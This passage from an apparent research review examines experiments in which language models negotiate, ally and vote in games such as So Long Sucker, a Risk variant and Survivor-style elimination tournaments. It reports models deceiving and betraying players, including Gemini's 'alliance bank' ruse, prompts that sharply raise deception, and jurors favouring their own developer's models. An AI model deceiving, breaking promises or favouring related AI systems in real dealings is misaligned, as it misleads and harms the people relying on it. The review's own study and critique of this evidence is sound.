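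Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games and received their gains from one game as a bonus. The researchers then gave the same starting chips and values to groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro, or of a program they had written for this game.

The program is a Bayesian agent, meaning that it starts with probabilities for what the chips are worth to the other players and revises them as it learns more. If Ben turns down a trade, the program rules out all the values at which he would have gained from it. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account how likely somebody is to accept. It accepts any offer from another player that would leave it better off.

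The table shows the results with three colours. The first column compares a group's total gains with the most it could have gained if someone who knew all the values had arranged the trades without making anyone worse off.

| Players | Share of possible gains | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested in accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
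| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agent | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o and people earned about the same in total, and the small difference is not statistically significant. But GPT-4o earned only about a third as much as people did from its own successful proposals. Its groups still did well because the other players usually accepted its proposals, which gave them most of the gain. A player who gave away too much on its own turn could make up for it when the others did the same.

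GPT-4o's generosity in the trading game is more revealing than GPT-4's readiness to give in to the Green Alliance in the six-party game, where the prompt had asked for compromise. The trading game's prompt told the models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that would lose them money. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both made some losing proposals anyway. In the games with two colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents per accepted proposal. The proposer also needed only one of the two other players to accept, which should have made it bolder than in a two-player game.

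Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogues may have taught the models to avoid friction. They also mention a tendency to give cautious answers and an aversion to unequal outcomes as possible explanations, but stress that the cause remains unclear. A proposal that loses money could equally be an arithmetic mistake. Asking the models to write several proposals and choose the best one made little difference. The researchers would have needed to compare an assistant with the same model before alignment training to isolate the effect of that training.

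Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, were not generous in this way. About 90 per cent of their offers were to swap one chip for one other, and they rarely proposed a trade that would lose them money. They earned much less than people did and couldn't reliably produce valid proposals. So not all assistants make large concessions, although these two may have been too weak at the game to show a bargaining style.

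Human players tended to ask for as many chips as they offered. Qian and colleagues read this as a norm of fairness, but people may also have traded one for one because it is an easy rule to follow. An equal number of chips doesn't mean an equal gain, as Ana's trade with Ben shows, and no player knew what the chips were worth to the others. When the players described their strategies afterwards, 112 answers mentioned making a profit and 56 mentioned working together.

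GPT-4o also often traded away chips early and then lacked them when a better offer came. Qian and colleagues give the example of a player who traded nine red chips for nine blue ones, gaining $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, a trade that would have been worth $2, but the first player had only one red chip left.

The Bayesian agent earned the most even though the others frequently rejected its proposals. It benefited from playing against copies of itself, which accept any trade that leaves them slightly better off. People often reject such small gains. The voters in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment turned down most offers only a little above the equilibrium price, so a program that asks for nearly everything might do much worse with them.

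The experiment had no mixed groups, so it doesn't show how these styles fare against one another. If GPT-4o played with two Bayesian agents, it would probably give up most of the gains on its own turns and get little back on theirs. Qian and colleagues expect that people who realise a model is generous may also start to demand more. Even then, the model would be in an easier position than Ana, Ben and Cleo, because two players in the chip game can't join forces to take what the third has.

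## Games in which every alliance must end

So Long Sucker is a four-player board game in which players need partners to survive, but only one can win. The mathematician Mel Hausner invented it in 1950 with John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. In early 2026 a developer had language models play it, first against one another and then against members of the public. In April 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a similar experiment with a game of conquest.

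### Why nobody can win alone

Each player starts with seven chips of one colour. To move, a player starts a new pile with a chip or puts one on top of an existing pile. That player then chooses who moves next from the players whose colour is missing from that pile. If the pile contains all four colours, the move goes to the player whose latest chip is furthest down.

When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player with that colour captures the pile, removes one chip from the game, keeps the rest and moves next. Captured chips of other colours are called prisoners, and their new owner can play them or give them away. A player who has to move but has no chips is out of the game unless somebody donates a prisoner, and the last player left wins.

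Suppose Red has just put a red chip on top of a valuable pile and wants to capture the pile by adding another red chip. Red cannot move next, because the pile now contains a red chip, and whoever moves next can cover that chip. Red needs another player who will leave the pile alone and give the move back.

In a mathematical analysis also titled *So Long Sucker*, De Carufel and Jerade (2024) give an example of such a deal. It is Yellow's turn, and Yellow is short of chips. Red asks Yellow to start a new pile with a blue prisoner and choose Red to move next. In return, Red promises to capture a pile that contains a yellow chip and give that chip to Yellow. Yellow has to act first, and the rules do not make Red keep the promise.

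The partnership cannot last, because the game continues until one player is left. Once Red and Yellow have eliminated the other two, they have little left to offer each other. De Carufel and Jerade work out when a player can force a win at this last stage without help. The inventors' published rules, *So Long Sucker* (Hausner, Nash and colleagues, 1964), state that a player must make temporary agreements to win, and that breaking one may at some point be to the player's advantage.

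An alliance can end without a betrayal, though. If Red and Yellow agree to help each other only until the other two are out, neither breaks a promise by attacking after that. A reader of *So Long Sucker*, the developer's post on the LessWrong forum about the experiment, suggested that players could even tell a partner how likely they are to turn on them. The game rewards players who leave an alliance at the right moment, which they can do with or without lying.

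### Short games, long games and silence

The developer, who posts as lout332, answered questions about the experiment in *Which AI Lies Best?* (2026), a Hacker News discussion. Four models first played 146 games against one another: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. A game took about 17 turns with three chips per player and about 54 with seven.

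The developer's first article, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), reports that GPT-OSS won 67 per cent of the short games but 10 per cent of the long ones, while Gemini's win rate rose from 9 to 90 per cent. The article concludes that deception becomes more effective as games become more complex. However, a second article with the same main title reports that Gemini won 70 per cent of the long games.

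A table in Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a summary of the same experiment, shows that the models could send messages in some games but not in others, which explains the difference.

| Game | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no messages | 9% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Short, with messages | 35% | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| Long, no messages | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
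| Long, with messages | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The first article compared short games without messages to long games with them. The second compared short and long games that were both without messages. The percentages fit 43 short games and ten long games of each kind, so Gemini's 70 and 90 per cent are seven and nine wins out of ten. That difference could easily be chance.

The reversal is probably real, but it is poor evidence about deception. Gemini gained about 60 percentage points from longer games when the models could not communicate, and about 55 when they could. Better planning or keeping better track of the chips would explain most of that gain.

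Messages mattered more in short games, where they raised Gemini's wins from four to 15 and cut GPT-OSS's from 29 to 14. GPT-OSS sent 62 per cent of all messages and made 156 of the 228 alliance proposals. Its messages may have irritated or helped its opponents, or the other models may have used theirs to combine against GPT-OSS, the strongest player. Either explanation is possible, because the articles do not report whom the models targeted in these games.

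### The alliance bank

In its most elaborate scheme, Gemini offered to hold another player's chips for safekeeping, called the arrangement an "alliance bank", and promised to donate the chips back once the board was clear. It then announced that the bank had closed and kept the chips. Under the original rules, a player cannot take back a transferred chip, and a player without chips survives only on donations, so anyone who deposited their last chips was relying on Gemini to keep them in the game.

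Gemini promised to return the chips and then kept them. That was a betrayal, whatever Gemini called the arrangement, even if it never technically lied, as the first article claims. It is unclear how often this happened, because the 23 uses of the phrase "alliance bank" in the messages could come from many games or from two or three.

The evidence that the models planned their lies is mixed. Each model could use a tool to write private notes, and the developer found 107 cases where these contradicted what a model told the others. In one clear case of deceit, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow with Blue's help and then betray Blue, while publicly inviting Yellow to cooperate. But Apart Research attributes nine of the contradictions to GPT-OSS, which according to the same page never used the tool, so at least one of these claims is wrong.

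The developer concludes from the missing notes that GPT-OSS was "bullshitting" rather than lying, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talking without caring what is true. This does not follow, because the tool was optional and GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers.

Both articles also count phrases they call gaslighting, meaning attempts to make others doubt what they have seen. They attribute 237 of these to Gemini, but the listed phrases, such as "look at the board" and "as promised", are ones an honest player could also use. In the main example, Gemini tells Yellow that Yellow has no chips and that its supposed captures never happened. If Yellow had lost track of the game, Gemini was correcting a mistake.

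In 16 games among four copies of Gemini, the bank disappeared and the copies talked about taking turns. They used the word "rotation" 377 times, compared with 12 in the mixed games. One copy celebrated that they were five piles into the game and "still friends".

Both articles conclude that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. They point out that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but four identical players would do so on average however ruthlessly they played. The change in the messages is better evidence, but it has a simpler explanation. When a copy proposes taking turns, the other three players share its habits and are likely to find the idea sensible. To show that Gemini adapts to weakness, the developer would need to vary its opponents' skill while keeping their willingness to cooperate the same.

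### 605 games against people

From 19 January to 19 February 2026, anyone could play against three models in a web browser. The models used in these games were the original four plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. People won 535 of the 605 completed games (88.4 per cent), whereas four equally good players would each win 25 per cent.

The second article emphasises that Gemini 3 Flash's win rate fell from 70 per cent against other models to 3.7 per cent against people. But people won 88.4 per cent of those games, leaving 11.6 per cent for their three opponents, or an average of 3.9 per cent each. Gemini therefore did about as well as the average model playing against people.

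Qwen3 did best, with 9.4 per cent, or about nine wins. The article suggests that it survived because people ignored it, but people targeted each model roughly in proportion to how often they met it. Qwen3 accounted for 3.9 per cent of the chips that people removed and about 6 per cent of the models' seats in the line-ups that the article lists. Kimi K2 accounted for 51.1 per cent of the chips and about 55 per cent of the seats.

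The article also claims that mixed teams of models are harder to beat than three copies of one model. People won only 60 per cent of their games against one mixed team, but they played only five. Against three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash they won 69 per cent of 13 games, and against three copies of Gemini 3 Flash they won 88 per cent of 25. The copies of Gemini 3 Flash had taken turns when they played without a person, but this did not help them stop a person from winning.

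Only about a tenth of the 6,047 sessions ended in a completed game. If people tended to quit when they were losing, their true success rate would be lower than their rate in completed games. The article's evidence against this is that the person had already been knocked out in only 0.7 per cent of the 2,900 games that people started and abandoned. This evidence is weak, because nobody had been knocked out yet in 98 per cent of those games, and a player can be losing badly before anyone is knocked out.

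People needed to win only 12 per cent of the abandoned games to stay above 25 per cent overall, so they were very probably better than the models. But the figure of 88.4 per cent covers only those who stayed to the end, and they may have been the ones who understood the rules.

The software may also have influenced the results. Players in the Hacker News discussion reported that a request for donations froze the game, that a green chip landed on another green chip without capturing it, and that a model with only prisoners could not move. The developer soon fixed the freeze. If a model cannot play its prisoners, it is out of the game for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

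### Aiming at the wrong opponent

When the models captured a pile, they targeted another model 86 per cent of the time and the person 14 per cent. With all four players still in the game, two of each model's three opponents are models, so choosing at random would target a model about 67 per cent of the time. In nearly all games the first player eliminated was a model, after which choosing at random would target a model only 50 per cent of the time. The models therefore attacked one another more often than they would have at random, while the person was usually on the way to winning.

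In many games, weaker players do better if they combine against the leader. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, a 2006 paper, studies duels among three players. In one version, a randomly chosen player picks an opponent and eliminates them with a fixed probability. The best strategy is to aim at the stronger opponent. The table applies these rules to players who hit their target 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time.

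| Whom they aim at | Strongest wins | Middle wins | Weakest wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Everyone aims at the stronger opponent | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| The two weaker players aim at each other, the strongest at the middle one | 63% | 14% | 22% |

In the second row, two opponents with a combined accuracy of 100 aim at the strongest player, while only the strongest, with an accuracy of 80, aims at the middle player. The strongest is therefore eliminated first 100 times out of 180. In the third row, nobody aims at the strongest player, who always reaches the final duel. The weaker players can avoid this outcome without making a promise, because each only has to notice who is ahead.

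The models' targets resemble the third row. People have done better in similar positions. For example, the weaker players in Vinacke and Arkoff's board game allied with each other. The models also seem to have known the person was there, since 92 per cent of their private notes mention the person's colour. This evidence is limited, because Kimi K2 wrote nearly 90 per cent of those notes and a model can mention a colour when it is only listing who has which chips.

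The 86 per cent figure may partly reflect where people put their chips. A player who captures a pile can only remove chips that are in it, so if people placed theirs carefully, the models had fewer chances to remove them. To rule this out, one would have to count how often a model could have removed the person's chip but removed another model's instead.

The second article calls this infighting the main reason people won, but poor play may have mattered just as much. Players on Hacker News described models that announced a capture and then started a new pile, or gave the move to someone who was about to capture their chips. One person won without discussing strategy or permanently losing a chip. On LessWrong, another player found that Kimi K2 kept making up who held what, and the developer agreed that the model struggled to follow the game.

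These two explanations overlap, because a model that does not know who has the most chips cannot gang up on the leader. A fairer test would show each model every player's chip count and the legal captures before each move. If the models still spared the leader, the problem would be strategic. Alignment training is a less likely cause. It might make an assistant reluctant to attack anyone, but these models attacked one another readily.

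### Conquest with secret goals

*Cooperate to Compete* uses a simplified version of the board game Risk, with four players and a map of 12 territories. Ten of these form four regions, one in each corner, and the other two control the routes across the middle. Each player has a secret goal of controlling a particular pair of diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. The map has only two such pairs, so at least two players always want the same regions. Players with different goals make better partners, but only one of them can win.

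Players see only the territories they own and those next to them. On each turn, a player receives new troops and can attack, send up to two troops to help an opponent, and open one private conversation of at most eight messages. Deals are not binding.

In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted and allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, and Yellow's private explanations of its moves show that it only pretended to forgive Blue. Yellow accepted Blue's help again, then attacked Blue to win on turn 17.

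Forty students and academics at Berkeley played 82 games, each against three models. The models came from a pool of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions with models only. In one set of replays, models drawn at random from the pool took the person's seat, and in another Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

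| Measure | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived the other | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |
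| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The paper puts the share of games in which people closed a deal at 73.5 per cent in the introduction and a detailed appendix table, but at 83.5 per cent in the main results. The lower figure is better supported, and both are well below the models' rates. The difference in immediate acceptance is clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro but less certain for the average model (p = 0.057).

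People and models differed most clearly in how they promised troops. People promised troops in about one deal in 16 and received more than five such promises for each one they made. The average model promised more than it received, and Gemini 3.1 Pro promised almost twice as much as it received. This resembles GPT-4o's generosity in the chip-trading game, but here it strengthened a rival who might later attack.

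Gemini 3.1 Pro still won as often as people did. Like people, it spoke to more opponents than the average model and was more willing to attack somebody it had negotiated with. An agent can apparently give a lot away and win if it chooses its partners well or is better at the rest of the game.

As in the six-party game, the prompt may partly explain why the models agree so readily. It describes the negotiation tool, called "collude", as a way to form alliances and propose "mutually beneficial deals". The researchers gave human players the rules but no advice on tactics.

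### Keeping promises while deceiving

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that was a significantly more reliable partner than people, although the paper's summary claims this of the models in general. People kept 65.4 per cent of their promises and the average model kept 70.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

To count promises, the researchers had GPT-5.2 extract the explicit agreements from each conversation, and a program then checked what the players did afterwards. A vague "I have your back" did not count as a promise of troops. Agents also choose their actions from a short list, so this method should mistake fewer errors for broken promises than the one used for Diplomacy.

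GPT-5.2 also judged whether a player had deceived the other, and it could read the private explanations of whoever started the conversation. The researchers had no such explanations from human players. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived others more often than the average model but also kept more of its promises. An agent can keep its promises while hiding its goal or misleading an ally about a third player. If only broken promises were counted, Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank as the most trustworthy player in the table.

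The judge's definition of deception includes hiding something important in bad faith, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary secrecy in a game with secret goals. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often these models would deceive a user.

### A sentence or two in the prompt

The researchers next changed one player's instructions while the other three kept theirs. They used 162 starting positions, including the original 82. One version of the player could not negotiate. The others received up to three extra sentences of advice, for example to use deception when necessary or to propose deals that favoured their own side.

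| Change | Games won | Immediate acceptance | Troop promises received, per deal | Deception | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 68.5% | 0.29 | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | | | | |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 66.9% | 0.31 | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% | 51.5% | 0.44 | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Seek troops | 30.9% | 55.2% | 0.56 | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive | 32.7% | 60.6% | 0.31 | 83.0% | 62.2% |

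A player won only about half as often when unable to negotiate, so talking matters much more here than it did among the copies of Cicero. A player who kept to one partner became more honest and reliable but also seemed to win less, though the drop in wins could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

When advised to bargain harder, the player reached agreement in 95 per cent of its negotiations, slightly more than before, and received more promises of troops. The other models had evidently been willing to give more before the advice, but the player had not been asking, so by default these agents settle for less than they could get.

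Deception brought no clear advantage over asking openly. The player told to deceive won 53 of 162 games and the player told to seek troops won 50, a difference too small to be meaningful. The player told to seek troops deceived others about as often as before and kept nearly as many promises. The other two prompts reduced promise-keeping, and the advice to bargain harder also increased deception without mentioning it. Developers who prompt an agent to negotiate harder may therefore unintentionally make it less honest.

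The size of the gains is less certain than it appears from the table. The p-values for the three successful prompts are between 0.017 and 0.041, but all three comparisons use the same 36 wins by the unchanged player. Four players of equal average strength should each win 25 per cent of games, so the unchanged player may have been somewhat unlucky, unless it had worse starting positions than the others. The gains are between six and eight percentage points when measured against 25 per cent, instead of between nine and ten.

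Adding one sentence raised the share of negotiations involving deception from 21 to 83 per cent. A new instruction could therefore override whatever cooperative habit the models had learned in alignment training. The researchers argue that a harmless-looking game can draw out deception that a model would refuse if asked for it directly. However, they tested the sentence only inside the game, where players expect to be deceived, and not in a real negotiation.

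The successful prompts also worked only against opponents that had not received them. If all four players bargained harder, each would still win 25 per cent of the games on average, and they might reach fewer deals. The modified agents never played against people, who would also be tougher opponents because they already make more counteroffers and walk away more often.

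## How eliminated models choose the winner

In some games, eliminated players vote to decide the winner. Coalition theory does not predict how a model that can no longer win will vote, just as it could not predict Cleo's vote in the ten-round game. The model might repay an ally, punish a traitor, back the better player or favour a finalist that resembles it.

Board game players have long complained about kingmaking. Skeleton Code Machine's game design article *Is kingmaking a problem to be solved?* quotes a definition in which players who can't win choose the winner out of friendship, a grudge or revenge for earlier attacks. Fear of that revenge can also stall the game by making everyone reluctant to attack.

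Mathematical theory has the same gap. *Stable Winning Coalitions* describes a three-player game in which two players can guarantee that one of them wins, while the third decides which one. The two can't share the prize, but they have a reason to cooperate because the third player might pick either of them. The theory identifies the pair but doesn't determine which of them the third player will pick. Some analyses of such games assume an answer, for example that beaten players take revenge on whoever spoiled their chances. Experiments are needed to find out what language models do, and two tournaments have recorded thousands of these votes.

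### Seven players and five jurors

Connacher Murphy of Stanford University published *Agent Island* in May 2026 and based its game on the television show *Survivor*. Seven different models play under random labels such as PXBB. Each of the first five rounds goes as follows:

1. In random order, each remaining player picks another for a private talk.
2. Each player makes a speech to the others about why it should stay.
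3. Each player votes privately to eliminate somebody and writes down its reasons. The player with the most votes leaves, and chance breaks ties.
4. All seven models, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

The two survivors then make final speeches, and the five eliminated models vote to choose the winner. A ruthless player may survive longer, but to win it needs three votes from models it may have helped to eliminate.

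Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. To rank them, he estimated a skill for each model and assumed that its chance of winning is its own skill divided by the total skill of everyone in the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. If only those two played, GPT-5.5 would win with a probability of

5.64 / (5.64 + 3.10) ≈ 0.645.

Against six opponents with a skill of 1, the model would win 48 per cent of games. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent. If all seven players were equally skilled, each would win 14 per cent. The rating covers the whole game, so it does not separate how well the model survives the votes from how well it persuades the jury.

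### Broken pacts in one game

Murphy prints excerpts from one game that show how much reason a jury may have for resentment. Before the third vote, a player called QSZX pointed out that PXBB and XTFR were using the same phrases about which behaviour deserved elimination, and accused them of coordinating. PXBB had just told everyone that the two had agreed on a common criterion. Three players then voted QSZX out, all objecting to its preoccupation with who was working with whom.

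PXBB was one of the three. QSZX said that it and PXBB had agreed in that same round not to vote for each other, which would make PXBB's vote a betrayal. PXBB and XTFR went on to the final. There, XTFR told the jury that it had voted out a close ally, ZJLW, in the previous round, and offered this as proof that it put its rules above its friendships. XTFR and ZJLW had a pact not to vote for each other, with an exception for evasive or inconsistent behaviour.

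PXBB won. Murphy prints reasons only from the third vote, so we can't tell from them whether QSZX held the broken pact against PXBB. Since three votes were enough, PXBB could have won without QSZX's support.

Jurors can also blame the wrong player. QSZX's ally FDDZ voted against ZJLW in round three partly because it believed that ZJLW had joined PXBB and XTFR in voting against QSZX in round two. FDDZ was mistaken. Six players voted in round two, and QSZX received three votes but stayed in, so the player who left must also have received three. That player could not vote against itself, and PXBB and XTFR had voted against QSZX, so the three votes must have come from QSZX, FDDZ and ZJLW. An experimenter who looks only for revenge against actual betrayers would miss mistakes like this one.

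### Voting for a relative

In his own analysis, Murphy tested whether jurors favour finalists from their own developer, using about 1,800 votes from games in which the two finalists came from different developers. Because some developers' models are more popular with all jurors, he compared the votes that each developer's finalists received from its own models with those they received from other jurors.

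On average, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.7 to 11.8. The estimates for individual developers vary widely.

| Finalist's developer | Extra support from its own models, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
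| Anthropic | 3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| All others together | 3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the data don't show that Claude models are free of favouritism, because Anthropic's interval includes the overall average of 8.3. The figures for Google and xAI are too imprecise to tell whether those companies' models are more like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

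Jurors' favouritism towards their own developer's models has a modest effect on who wins. One juror decides the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time if each votes at random. Under that assumption, a juror from the finalist's own developer raises the finalist's chance of winning by about three percentage points on average, and by about six for OpenAI. OpenAI models filled roughly a fifth of the seats, so an OpenAI finalist usually had about one such juror. Favouritism in the final vote is therefore far too small to explain GPT-5.5's lead. OpenAI finalists also received an estimated 61 per cent of the votes cast by other developers' models.

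The 8.3-point difference should be treated with some caution for two reasons. First, some jurors in the comparison group share a developer with the rival finalist and may favour that finalist, so the difference from a neutral juror is probably somewhat smaller. Second, the calculation treats all of a developer's finalists as equally popular. If GPT-5.5 faced juries with more OpenAI models than weaker OpenAI finalists did, its general popularity would look like favouritism. Comparing jurors within the same game would remove this second problem, because they all choose between the same two finalists.

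Murphy points out that the result undermines his own ranking method, which assumes that a model's skill does not depend on its opponents. If jurors favour models from their own developer, a model will do better when many of its opponents share its developer.

### How jurors could favour a hidden relative

The jurors saw only random labels, which did not show who had made each finalist. One possible explanation is that models from the same developer write alike, and a juror finds a speech persuasive because it resembles what the juror would have written. Another is that similar training has given them similar ideas of what a deserving winner does. A juror might even recognise a model from its own developer by its writing and favour it deliberately.

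A fourth possibility is that the favouritism starts before the final. If similar models find it easier to cooperate, they will form more alliances with one another, and a juror that votes for a related model may be supporting a former ally.

| Explanation | Possible test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared style | Have another model rewrite both final speeches in one style | The favouritism shrinks |
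| Shared standards | Ask models beforehand what a winner should have done, and score the finalists on each juror's answer | Jurors choose finalists who meet their standards, whoever made them |
| Recognition | Ask jurors to guess the developers, then repeat the vote with true and false labels | Jurors guess well, and their votes follow the labels |
| Earlier alliances | Show the game to models that did not play in it | The favouritism disappears among these outsiders |

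The printed game shows why style and standards are hard to separate. PXBB, XTFR and ZJLW all praised specific, consistent rules that others could check, and all three judged QSZX by that standard. They may have valued the same conduct or responded to familiar wording. The printed extracts don't identify the model behind each label, so these three may be unrelated.

Other setups reveal the models' names. *Game 8df236fb* is a discussion among five models from four companies, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.1. The prompt lists all five by name and includes the rule that only the winner of a private vote will survive, while the others will be shut down. Every voter is still a candidate and can vote for itself, so the game doesn't show how eliminated models choose a winner. Researchers could measure how much recognizing a model affects those choices by running a series of games in which eliminated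 jurors see real names, no names or swapped names.

Models may also favour models from the same company outside games. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes a class that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write software for putting questions to a council of models from five companies. Claude Code made Claude the chairman. This is only an anecdote, and Claude Code knew the models' names, so it is weak evidence about jurors who see random labels.

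### Do jurors punish betrayal?

In Lech Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* (2025), jurors vote against a finalist instead of for one. Eight models play under the labels P1 to P8. In each round, they make a public statement, rank the others as partners for private talks, exchange three short private messages in pairs, and secretly vote to eliminate a player. When two players remain, the six eliminated players vote to remove one finalist, and the other wins. With two finalists, this is equivalent to voting for a winner, as in *Agent Island*, but here the jurors explain their objections to the loser.

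Mazur tested 24 models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4.5 Preview and a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on top, almost level. His page summarises why juries rejected four of the others:

- Llama 3.3 70B seemed self-serving and cutthroat.
- Amazon Nova Pro seemed manipulative and inconsistent in its integrity.
- Mistral Large 2 seemed to put short-term gains above trust.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed opportunistic and not always open.

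According to the summaries, all four had some strategic ability. If the stated reasons are the real ones, these juries gave more weight to how a finalist had treated others than to how skilfully it had played.

But the finalists had already given the jurors those reasons. In the final speeches that Mazur quotes, DeepSeek R1, MiniMax-Text-01 and Grok 2 each accuse a different opponent, in slightly different words, of putting self-interest above loyalty. A juror that calls the loser selfish may be responding to a broken promise or repeating the speech it has just read. Since both finalists can make this accusation, the winner may well have faced it too.

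Mazur also charts how often each model betrays a "buddy", meaning a partner from its private talks. Some of these cases may not be betrayals in the sense used here, because two players can talk privately without promising each other anything. In other cases the betrayal is clear. In one game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to break with the player it called its closest ally because that player would be too strong in the final rounds. Llama 3.3 70B voted out a partner because their alliance had "run its course".

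The charts report betrayals and success with juries separately, so they can't show whether a juror is more likely to reject a finalist who betrayed it. Even if models that frequently betray others lose more finals, the reason might be partly that jurors they hadn't betrayed also disapprove of their reputation.

The expected jury vote also influences who reaches the final. DeepSeek R1 urged an ally to eliminate P2 immediately because P2 would appeal more to the jury than they would. Gemini 2.0 Flash offered another player its vote if that player promised to tell the jury that Gemini had masterminded an earlier elimination. If players remove popular rivals early, the finalists' results are a biased measure of how loyal and disloyal players do in front of a jury.

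Neither tournament is a controlled test of reward and revenge. For that, an experimenter would have to choose at random which finalist had broken a promise to a juror, make sure the juror knew, and keep the rest of the game the same. A model that had only read the transcript would also vote. If it too rejected the promise-breaker, it would probably be because it disapproved of the conduct, but a stronger reaction from the betrayed juror would suggest resentment. Replacing the broken promise with a favour that put the finalist at a disadvantage would test gratitude in the same way.

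Murphy has published the complete game logs, including private messages, votes and reasons, so researchers could try a rougher version now. Within each game, they could compare the votes of jurors whom a finalist had betrayed with the votes of jurors it had not, since both groups choose between the same two finalists. The groups would still differ in other ways, because a finalist can only betray a player who had some agreement with it, and a former ally may have liked that finalist better to begin with.

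## Choosing partners and remembering who blocked a deal

A juror in an elimination game judges the other players once, after the game ends. Agents that will meet again can use such judgements to decide whom to work with and whose objections to ignore. Two experiments from 2026 tested these abilities separately. One had agents choose their groups without any shared history, and the other used agents that had a long shared history but could not choose their partners.

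### Six agents form groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each subject, a group is as good as its best member. Its worth is the average of these best scores minus a cost of coordination, which rises with the number of members k:

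v(S) = average of the best scores in S − 0.15 × k^1.3.

The members share this worth equally. The paper illustrates the formula with three agents, whose scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76).

| Group | Best scores | Average | Cost | Worth | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 0.68, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| First and second | 0.68, 0.65, 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
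| All three | 0.68, 0.65, 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Guo and colleagues compare the last two rows, where a third member adds skill but is a net loss. They do not mention that the formula favours working alone, as the first row shows. Each of the three agents would get between 0.30 and 0.34 alone, about three times as much as in a pair.

The same is true of the main experiment, which used six agents, two each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 versions. Using the paper's printed scores, each agent is worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, and no group could give a member more than 0.20, so under the formula the only Nash-stable outcome (one in which no single agent would rather move) is all six working separately.

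The groups that formed averaged about two members. They could still count as stable because Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents which group they preferred, not by applying the formula.

Each episode began with a question. In every round the agents said whether they wanted to stay or move, and one of them moved. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. There were 400 episodes for each of six methods, or 2,400 in total.

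| How agents chose | Stable outcomes | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | not applicable |
| Largest immediate share | 52.1% | 71% |
| Plain prompt | 41.8% | 64% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 62.7% | 79% |
| Guided procedure | 73.2% | 86% |

The guided procedure tells an agent to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, consider how much effort coordination would take, and then state a preference. Groups formed this way also answered 81 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 72 per cent for groups formed with the plain prompt.

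It is unclear which games these rates describe. The paper gives them for six agents, and reports different rates for the guided procedure with four agents (82.3 per cent) and eight (64.8 per cent). *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), the first author's doctoral thesis, gives the same three rates for plain prompts, step-by-step reasoning and the guided procedure, but as overall rates across games with 4, 8 and 16 agents.

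### Consistent or correct?

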